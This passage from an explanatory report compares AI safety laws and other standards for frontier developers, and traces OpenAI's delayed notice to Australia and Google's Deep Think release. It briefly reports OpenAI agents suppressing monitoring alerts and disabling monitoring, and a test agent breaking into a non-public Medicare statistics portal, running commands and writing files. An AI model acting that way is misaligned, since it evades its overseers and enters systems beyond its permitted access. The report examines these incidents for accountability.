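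Outsiders can't find out whether a company has reported a particular incident, because the reports are exempt from the public records law too. In October 2026, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That sounds closer to the fourth definition than the Hugging Face hack does, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it under SB 53. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

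### Misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. These bans apply wherever a statement appears, so a company could break the law in an interview or in its voluntary safety policy.

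Laws against false statements apply more easily to false accounts of what happened than to broken promises. If Larch's chief executive said after the release that testers had received the full two weeks they were promised to look for catastrophic risks, that would be false. The promise itself was not false if Larch meant to keep it when making it.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed the testers had two weeks, but never asked, might meet the first condition and fail the second. To decide whether the exception applies, an investigator would need to find out what people in the company knew when they made the statement, which usually means reading internal documents.

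### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's SB 53. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* gives the Act's computing threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A provider above the threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, so outsiders should have to guess less than in California.

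The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act's *Article 55* and its accompanying definition, the term covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of victims. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it applies the rules, but its *General FAQ* states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

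Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission. They must evaluate the model with methods that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development and use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

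A large developer with an almost empty framework might comply with much of California's SB 53, but European law would still require it to test its model and reduce the risks. However, the requirement to "assess and mitigate" doesn't specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough.

The Code of Practice is meant to supply that measure. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. A company that signs the Code therefore does not have to prove that its own method is adequate, but it takes on more specific commitments, such as writing a Safety and Security Framework, which Article 55 does not mention.

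For outsiders, the Code's main benefit is the public summary of that framework. Confidentiality rules cover what a company submits to the Commission under Article 55, so a European regulator may know much more about a model than any journalist can.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 in most respects, especially since legislators amended it to define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The clearest difference is the deadline for disclosing incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it. Illinois's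 SB 315 will add an audit requirement in 2028.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where this happens. By the end of November 2026 it had not happened. The main federal attempts were an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. None is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Federal pressure may still affect state laws. Colorado replaced its own, broader AI law with a milder version after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled.

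The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Its original text would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

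### General laws that reach safety promises

Complying with SB 53 does not protect a company from other laws, because the statute's duties are expressly cumulative. Some of those laws are much older than AI and cover conduct that SB 53 does not.

Laws against unfair and deceptive practices are the most obvious laws to apply. In general, a business deceives the public if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions, even if it doesn't intend to mislead them. If Larch advertised that independent experts examine every model for two weeks, and they don't, customers who chose Larch for that reason have a complaint, whichever document the promise came from. A vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" is much harder to prove false.

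A public nuisance claim doesn't require the developer to have made a promise. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as safety or health, and has traditionally been used against polluters, among others. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relies on both theories. The state alleges that the company's testing endangered the public. It also alleges that the company's practices violated the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet accepted either theory in this case.

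States can also sue developers for negligence and defective products. Florida's ten-count suit over ChatGPT combines those claims with claims of deceptive practices, fraud and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit is about harm to users, including children. OpenAI has responded to state suits of this kind by pointing to the protections built into ChatGPT.

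Securities law became relevant to safety promises when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can sue the company if the registration statement contained a material untruth or a misleading omission. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them, and good faith does not excuse the company, although it can under SB 53. Once shares are trading, the ban on securities fraud also covers what the company says outside the registration statement, but investors who sue under that ban must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

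A prospectus is also useful to people who don't plan to invest, because a company has strong legal reasons to be careful about what it says there. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's prospectus has over 90 pages of risks, including a warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide slowdown. An observer can compare such passages with the company's other public statements.

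Securities law compensates investors who lose money because a statement was misleading, so a broken safety promise that doesn't affect the share price is unlikely to lead to a securities case.

### Should the law enforce rules that companies write?

The most serious objection to SB 53 is that it enforces whatever a company chooses to write in its safety framework. Gallagher finds that laws of this type set few minimum standards for a framework, provide no independent check that the company followed it, and don't prevent the company from weakening it. The text of SB 53 largely supports her. It lists ten subjects but sets no required level for any of them. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. A company that weakens its framework only has to explain the change publicly.

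The design may also discourage good promises, because a developer that writes twenty precise rules can break the law in many more ways than one that promises a "holistic judgment."

Industry influence explains some of the law's weakness. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, and the amendments on incidents and internal use are consistent with that account. But these amendments don't show that the law's basic design was a mistake.

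Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, defends that design. As Gallagher summarises his argument, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe them. The statute lends this view some support. It includes one technical number, the threshold of 10^26 operations, and requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year. A rule about which safeguards a dangerous model needs would be harder to write and might go out of date sooner. A bad rule could also make companies spend money and effort on the wrong protections.

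Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right about legislators, but she doesn't think the companies should write the standards instead. Her model is financial accounting, where an independent board with technical expertise writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to work out how to achieve them.

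An expert board could revise its standards far more often than a legislature, so Ball's point about speed applies less to it. The shortage of knowledge is a bigger problem, because if nobody knows which test would show that a highly deceptive model is safe, an independent board doesn't either. That is a good reason not to prescribe safeguards for the most advanced models yet, but it doesn't justify leaving out duties that need no new science, such as a minimum period for outside testing or a requirement to report when a model breaks into someone else's computer.

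California has since moved towards independent checking. CIO Dive reported that the governor signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. These laws address the second weakness Gallagher identified much more than the first, because an assessor under SB 53 would still measure a developer against what the developer itself wrote.

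Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed additions could favor established companies by imposing expenses that newer rivals can't afford, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. SB 53 already partly addresses this concern by applying its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and any new duties could use the same threshold.

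### The duties and what outsiders can see

| Duty | Who owes it | Since when | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | The text, but rarely whether the company follows it |
| Publish a material change and its justification within 30 days (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | The new text and the reasons; the old text only if someone saved it |
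| Publish a transparency report by the day of release (SB 53) | All frontier developers; only large ones must summarise risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | The report and its date |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use to the state (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk (SB 53) | All frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Anonymised yearly information, from 2027 |
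| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk (SB 53) | All frontier developers; large ones also about their frameworks | 1 January 2026 | The statement, but often not the facts needed to test it |
| Evaluate models, mitigate systemic risk and report serious incidents (EU AI Act) | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | The Commission's list of models, but little of what providers submit |
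| Follow the Code of Practice (EU) | Providers that sign it | From signing | A summary of the safety framework |
| Publish a framework and disclose incidents within 72 hours (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | The framework |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Businesses in general | Before AI | The company's claims, and evidence that emerges in court |
| Avoid creating a public nuisance | Anyone | Before AI | Harm or danger that becomes public |
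| Make no materially misleading statements to investors | Companies that sell shares to the public | From the registration of the shares | The prospectus and later filings |

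## What the public can reasonably expect beyond promises and statutes

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". There is no clear promise that OpenAI broke by waiting, and no court or regulator has found the delay illegal, so if the response fell short, it was by the standard of what people could reasonably expect.

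Critics often appeal to community expectations of avoiding harm, but that phrase is too vague to check anyone's conduct against. A critic can make the expectation testable by writing "a developer should warn the owner of a system within 15 days of learning that its model broke into the system" instead of "OpenAI should have acted more responsibly." The critic then has to show that this standard is more than a personal preference, and can look for support in four places.

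### Where an expectation can come from

One is what careful companies in the same position do, which shows that a precaution is possible and affordable. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity, meaning a model doing things its users did not intend. This is weak evidence of practice, because Orr was describing what Anthropic would do, at a hearing about a rival's failure. Anthropic said it had found no Australian cases of its own, so it had not had to notify the authorities there.

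Even a well-established practice can be too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This is a particular danger with frontier developers, since they are few and compete to release models first.

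The legal standard of reasonable care avoids this problem because it measures a company's conduct against what a reasonable person in its position would have done, whatever its rivals do. Courts use it in negligence lawsuits, but an observer can apply it without suing anyone. However, reasonable people disagree about what it requires, and courts have had little opportunity to say what care a developer owes to strangers whose systems its agents might enter.

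Surveys are the most direct evidence of what the public wants, but they seldom cover the conduct in dispute. In August 2026 the pollster JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, which credits Politico with obtaining the figures. Respondents answered before the news about the government websites came out. The survey shows that many Australians are wary of AI, but not how soon they think a company should report a break-in.

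A more useful survey question would be, "If an AI company learns that its system has entered another organisation's computers without permission, how soon should it tell that organisation?" The possible answers should include "after it has finished investigating", because nearly everyone will favour a faster warning if they are given no reason to wait. Anyone citing a survey to support an expectation should take the results from the pollster's own page, rather than rely on percentages from a newspaper, and give the exact question, the dates, the number of people and how the pollster chose them.

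Finally, governments and industry bodies endorse norms that are not yet binding and may never become so. On 10 November 2026 Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI incident. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing the Guardian, reports that the government will also consider six duties for AI companies, including notifying it quickly of incidents and allowing independent evaluation of their models. These norms have official authority, but "consider" doesn't commit the government to act and "quickly" sets no deadline. Governments also often write such norms only after something has gone wrong.

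Some existing laws set precise deadlines for reporting other kinds of incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator. Neither law covers every break-in by an AI agent, and where neither applies, a critic can cite their deadlines only by analogy.

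### The cost-benefit test for negligence

Learned Hand also supplied the best-known way to decide whether someone took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that its owner should have kept someone on board if the burden of doing so, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. A precaution is due when

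B < P × L.

This formula is useful outside court because a critic who uses it has to say what a precaution would cost and what it would prevent. Courts don't apply it mechanically, and a person who sues for negligence also has to prove other things, such as that the carelessness caused the harm.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, discovers that its model read files on another firm's server through a flaw in that firm's software. Larch can warn the firm now or investigate for four weeks first. The figures that follow are also invented.

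Warning the firm now would cost Larch $50,000 in extra staff and legal time. If Larch waits, there is a 3 per cent chance that a criminal will use the same flaw during those four weeks. If it warns the firm now, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Some risk remains because the firm needs a few days to repair the flaw. A criminal attack would cost the firm and its customers $10 million. The early warning lowers the probability by 2 percentage points, so P × L is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. That is four times the cost of warning the firm now, so Larch should do it.

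Here P is the reduction in risk from the precaution, because the other 1 per cent would remain even with the precaution. L includes everyone's losses. If Larch counted only the damage to its own reputation, it might conclude that it should keep quiet.

A critic can judge the precaution without knowing P exactly. Dividing B by L gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the precaution, which here is 0.5 per cent. Anyone who thinks an early warning would lower the risk by more than that should favour giving one.

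The test works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose Larch could spend $100 million on delaying a model to test it further for loss of control, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth the money if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be worth $1 billion, ten times the cost, while a reduction of 1 in a million would be worth only $1 million, a hundredth of the cost. There is no record of past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate P, and informed people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. Whether the formula favors the delay would then depend on the probability each of them assumed.

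If the imagined loss, L, is big enough, any precaution passes the test, however expensive. Putting a price on mass deaths is also controversial. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive than the formula implies, because no company could pay $1 trillion in damages.

The break-even point is still worth calculating. If a developer accepts the other figures but rejects the $100 million delay as too expensive, it is assuming that the extra tests would lower the risk by less than 1 in 10,000, and the public can reasonably ask why it believes that. But the formula can't show that the developer is wrong, so a critic who wants to make a stronger claim about catastrophic risk needs other support, such as a norm that governments have endorsed.

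### How to stop the standard from moving

Promises and statutes have a fixed text and a date, but a company could fairly complain that expectations are vague, that they change with the news, and that critics can choose the standard after seeing the conduct. For example, Australia's government accepted the recommendations in November because of what OpenAI did between June and September, so using them to condemn OpenAI would mean applying a standard that its own conduct had prompted.

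The remedy is to state the expectation and its source before judging the conduct. The critic writes down:

- who should do what, in which circumstances and by when;
- the source of the expectation and its date, which must be earlier than the conduct;
- the best available source for a more lenient standard.

The critic then applies the same sentence to every company in the same position, including ones the critic admires.

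People often think about an expectation only after a scandal makes the news, so they can't honestly claim to have written it down beforehand. For them, the date of the source supporting the expectation matters most, because a critic can't backdate a regulation or a published survey. Campaign groups that follow the industry full time can do better by publishing their expectations in advance.

Expectations will and should still change under this rule, because people learn from accidents, but a new expectation applies only to conduct after it appeared. Critics must still judge how closely a law about personal data resembles a case about AI agents, but the rule lets readers see that judgement and disagree with it.

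### OpenAI's notice to Australia

The public can reasonably expect a developer that learns its model has entered another organisation's system without permission to tell that organisation within 15 days, even if the developer is still investigating. The 15-day limit comes from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and counts from discovery. The expectation to notify before the investigation ends comes from the European data regulation, which lets organisations supply information in stages. The best source for a more lenient standard is Australia's privacy law, which gives organisations up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information.

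The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

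Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The notice came 83 days after the break-in, or 84 counting from the US date.

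For about 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It had failed to detect the break-in, so the relevant expectation is how closely a developer should watch a model with internet access. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and had not told the agency. A critic who says OpenAI kept quiet for 84 days is therefore wrong about most of that period.

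#### Whether a promise or a law applied

None of the commitments in OpenAI's Governance Framework discussed earlier sets a deadline for warning a system's owner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", which suggests that it had no settled rule.

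SB 53 probably didn't apply, for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. Even if it did, its reports go to the Californian authorities, not to the organisation whose system a model has entered. The legal position in Australia is less certain. A press report carried by Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but that is a journalist's description, not a legal finding. It also says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

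#### Whether the delay was reasonable

The 29 days are almost twice the 15 in the stated expectation, but just within the 30 that Australian privacy law allows for working out whether a suspected breach of personal information is serious. But OpenAI had already recorded that its model had got into a government server, and the agency could not repair a flaw it didn't know about. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

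The cost-benefit test also favours an earlier warning. Telling the agency about an incident it had already found would have cost OpenAI very little. The week before the hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its data for possible incidents of this kind, but that is the cost of finding incidents, not reporting them. According to OpenAI's email, the flaw let someone give the server instructions without an account or password, and Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". Nobody knows how likely a criminal was to find the flaw too, but B was so small that even a slight chance would justify writing sooner.

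Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because the situation was new. Wanting the facts is reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes an agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning and corrected it later, and even after four weeks of checking, the warning it sent may have been inaccurate. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but IT-Online reports that OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Either OpenAI learned more after writing the email or the email was wrong.

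The novelty is a weaker excuse. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI was reviewing its old records to find other organisations its agents had affected, so it could have decided how to warn them before it found any.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister. The break-in did not come up, though Altman may not have known about it.

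The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only after nine days. Other agencies waited longer to hear from OpenAI. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute's case was less urgent because the agents failed to get past its access controls and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

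OpenAI therefore fell short of what the public could reasonably expect, but the evidence doesn't establish that it broke a commitment or a legal duty. Its apology is consistent with this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "should have handled our response better". It no longer defends the delay, but it apologised after the event and under pressure from a prime minister, so the apology can't be the basis for the expectation.

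Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If OpenAI again takes four weeks to warn someone, critics can hold it to its promise of early notice. Australia's national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are also supposed to require notification, though the notification deadline is still unclear.

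## Finding evidence from outside the company

Outsiders know the exact date of OpenAI's break-in in Australia because the documents reached parliament. Most investigators have to work without such documents, relying on what a company publishes, what other people know and their own saved records. They can usually establish what a company published and when, less often what it did, and seldom what it knew.

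### Ranking the sources

The table ranks seven kinds of source roughly by how hard it would be for the company to dispute them. An archived page comes first because hardly anyone can dispute it, although it proves very little.

| Source | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Archived web pages | The exact words that were online on a given day | What the company did |
| Court papers | What staff wrote or swore to, if the papers include internal documents or testimony | That an accusation in a complaint is true |
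| Regulatory filings | What the company told investors or officials when a false statement could be costly | Anything the rules let the company leave out |
| Outside evaluators' reports | What a model did in tests that someone else ran | Anything the company did not let the evaluators see |
| System cards and their change logs | What the company disclosed about its tests | That the tests were thorough, or came before release |
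| The company's own incident reports | That the incident happened and the company knew of it | That the account is complete |
| Statements by staff | What the speaker saw | What went on elsewhere in the company |

Within each row, a statement that hurts the company is better evidence than one that helps it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, the warning level below its capability threshold. Google had no obvious reason to invent that. The card also reports that the model stayed below the capability threshold, which is what Google would want to find, so that result needs outside support.

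Court papers vary most in how much they can prove. California's complaint over the Hugging Face hack shows only what the state alleges, but an internal email produced as evidence in the same case could show what OpenAI's managers knew. The strength of an evaluator's report depends on how much access the evaluator had and who controls publication. An evaluator who had four days with a model and needs the company's permission to publish is a much weaker source than one who had a month and could publish without permission.

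It can be hard to prove when a system card was published. Google puts only the month on its Gemini 3.1 Pro card and warns that it may update its cards "from time-to-time", so anyone who wants to show that a card came late needs an archived copy from the right week. Model names can change too. In a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, Google DeepMind says it has renamed the version it first called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" and now uses that name, with a date attached, for a newer version. A critic who compared scores from two copies of the card could easily mix up the models.

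The table omits press reports because a report is only as reliable as the document or witness behind it, and even careful outlets make mistakes. For example, Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. A critic who copied that date into a timeline would give Google an easy error to point out.

### Which promises leave traces

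If a company promises to publish a report by a certain date, anyone can check whether it did. If it promises to protect a model's weights, outsiders usually can't see that it has kept the promise, and they often don't learn of a theft, because thieves and their victims both have reasons to keep quiet. A company's internal use of its models is just as hard to see, since the risk summaries that companies submit under SB 53 go to a state office that keeps them confidential.

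For many promises, the evidence isn't public, but someone outside the company holds a record. Larch's testers know how many days they had with the model, and the firm whose server the model entered has the logs. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. A journalist who wants to know when that testing took place can ask these three organisations, though their contracts may forbid them to answer.

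#### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against a company only if keeping its promise would probably have produced that evidence.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Larch published a report it had promised. A careful search would miss a published report perhaps 2 per cent of the time, and would always find nothing if Larch hadn't published one. After an empty search, the chance that Larch published the report falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

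Now suppose Larch had promised to protect the model's weights. With good security, there would be no news of a theft 99 per cent of the time, and with poor security there might still be none 90 per cent of the time. Hearing nothing therefore raises the chance that Larch's security is good from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. The lack of news is almost no evidence either way, whether a company cites it as reassurance or a critic finds it suspicious.

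Even when a document is supposed to be public, the observer should check that the deadline has passed, look everywhere the company normally posts such documents, ask the company, and record the date of the search. The claim "Google published no card" becomes false once the card appears, so the observer should write "Google had published no card by 9 April" instead.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published the report. The missing card was very good evidence that Google hadn't reported its tests, but it gave almost no indication of whether Google had run them.

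PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, kept a log of what followed. According to the log, Google published its first safety report almost a month after releasing the model to the public, and on 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI concludes that Google "explicitly violated" the Seoul commitments by not stating whether governments took part in the tests. British lawmakers later made a similar accusation in an open letter. The conclusion is PauseAI's own, but anyone can check the log's dates against archived copies, so it is useful even to people who disagree with the group.

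### The Gemini Deep Think timeline

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computing power to answer hard questions. In February 2026, Google released an upgrade that made Deep Think far better at reasoning. An investigator would want to know whether Google assessed the upgrade for severe risks before customers could use it.

In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which applied until April 2026, Google promised a risk assessment when it first released a new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It didn't promise to publish the assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not written a separate document for regulators, so the framework may also have legal force.

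- 1 August 2025: In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company explains that it ran full evaluations on an earlier Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. It found that the model had reached an early alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and added safeguards.
- November 2025: Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and reports on its risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) treats Deep Think as an optional mode of that model.
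- 12 February 2026: Google announces "a major upgrade" in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan get access that day, and selected researchers and companies can apply for it. Google publishes no safety results with the upgrade.
- 12 to 19 February: The Midas Project asks whether Google has published new risk evaluations. As Gallagher recounts, a spokesperson answers that Deep Think runs on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations apply. Asked again, Google adds that it has "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".
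- 19 February: Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, which reports a full evaluation under the framework "focusing on Deep Think mode".

#### What is established

For a week, customers could use the new Deep Think while the public had no safety results for it. The upgrade also clearly ran on Gemini 3.1. Gallagher inferred this from the timing, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* more or less confirms it by calling the new model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's release. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, also labels the February scores "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think".

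Google's first answer was therefore wrong, or at best badly incomplete. A spokesperson might have called Gemini 3.1 Pro the older model in good faith, because the new card describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But that doesn't explain how the old evaluations could have been enough, when Google ran a full set of new ones on the newer model.

The performance gain was large, though critics can overstate it. The upgrade scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar patterns. Gallagher compares this with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The fairer comparison is with the earlier preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1 per cent, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. An increase of almost 40 points still looks material. In August 2025, Google had treated smaller gains as a reason for full evaluations. The version of Deep Think it evaluated then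 had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

#### What remains inference

The dates don't show that Google released the upgrade untested, or that anyone there meant to mislead. The card gives its results "as of February, 2026", so the tests could have finished before or after the 12th. Google's second answer implies that the tests came before the release, but Google gave no date.

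According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements and that the company ran extra tests anyway. He welcomed the tests but called the delay in sharing them unacceptable.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, took a more lenient view while people still believed that the upgrade used the old model. He argued that releasing Deep Think added little danger, because anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already get similar performance from Gemini 3 Pro. He thought developers should test what a model can do with a large budget from the start. This is a good argument about how to test models, but it became a much weaker defence of this release once Google said the upgrade used a new model.

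The results, which nobody outside Google could have known on 12 February, were fairly reassuring. Google found that the model stayed below every capability threshold, and that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode in cyberattack tests once the cost of computing was taken into account.

Google could settle most of the question by publishing the date it finished the tests. That date would show whether it kept its promise to assess the model, but not whether it published on time. Under SB 53, Google had to publish a transparency report by the day of release if the upgraded Deep Think was a new or "substantially modified" frontier model.

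### What insiders can say, and to whom

An employee could have answered the question about Deep Think in a sentence. SB 53 legally protects some employees who answer such questions, but only if they speak to certain people.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem,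 and share the reports with directors every quarter. These records are confidential, but an investigator with legal powers could later use them to show what the board knew.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover a software engineer who merely noticed a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, so the engineer would have some protection if the company had broken SB 53. An employee who reports that the company broke a promise found only in a voluntary policy may have no protection under SB 53 unless the conduct was dangerous enough or the company also made misleading statements about it.

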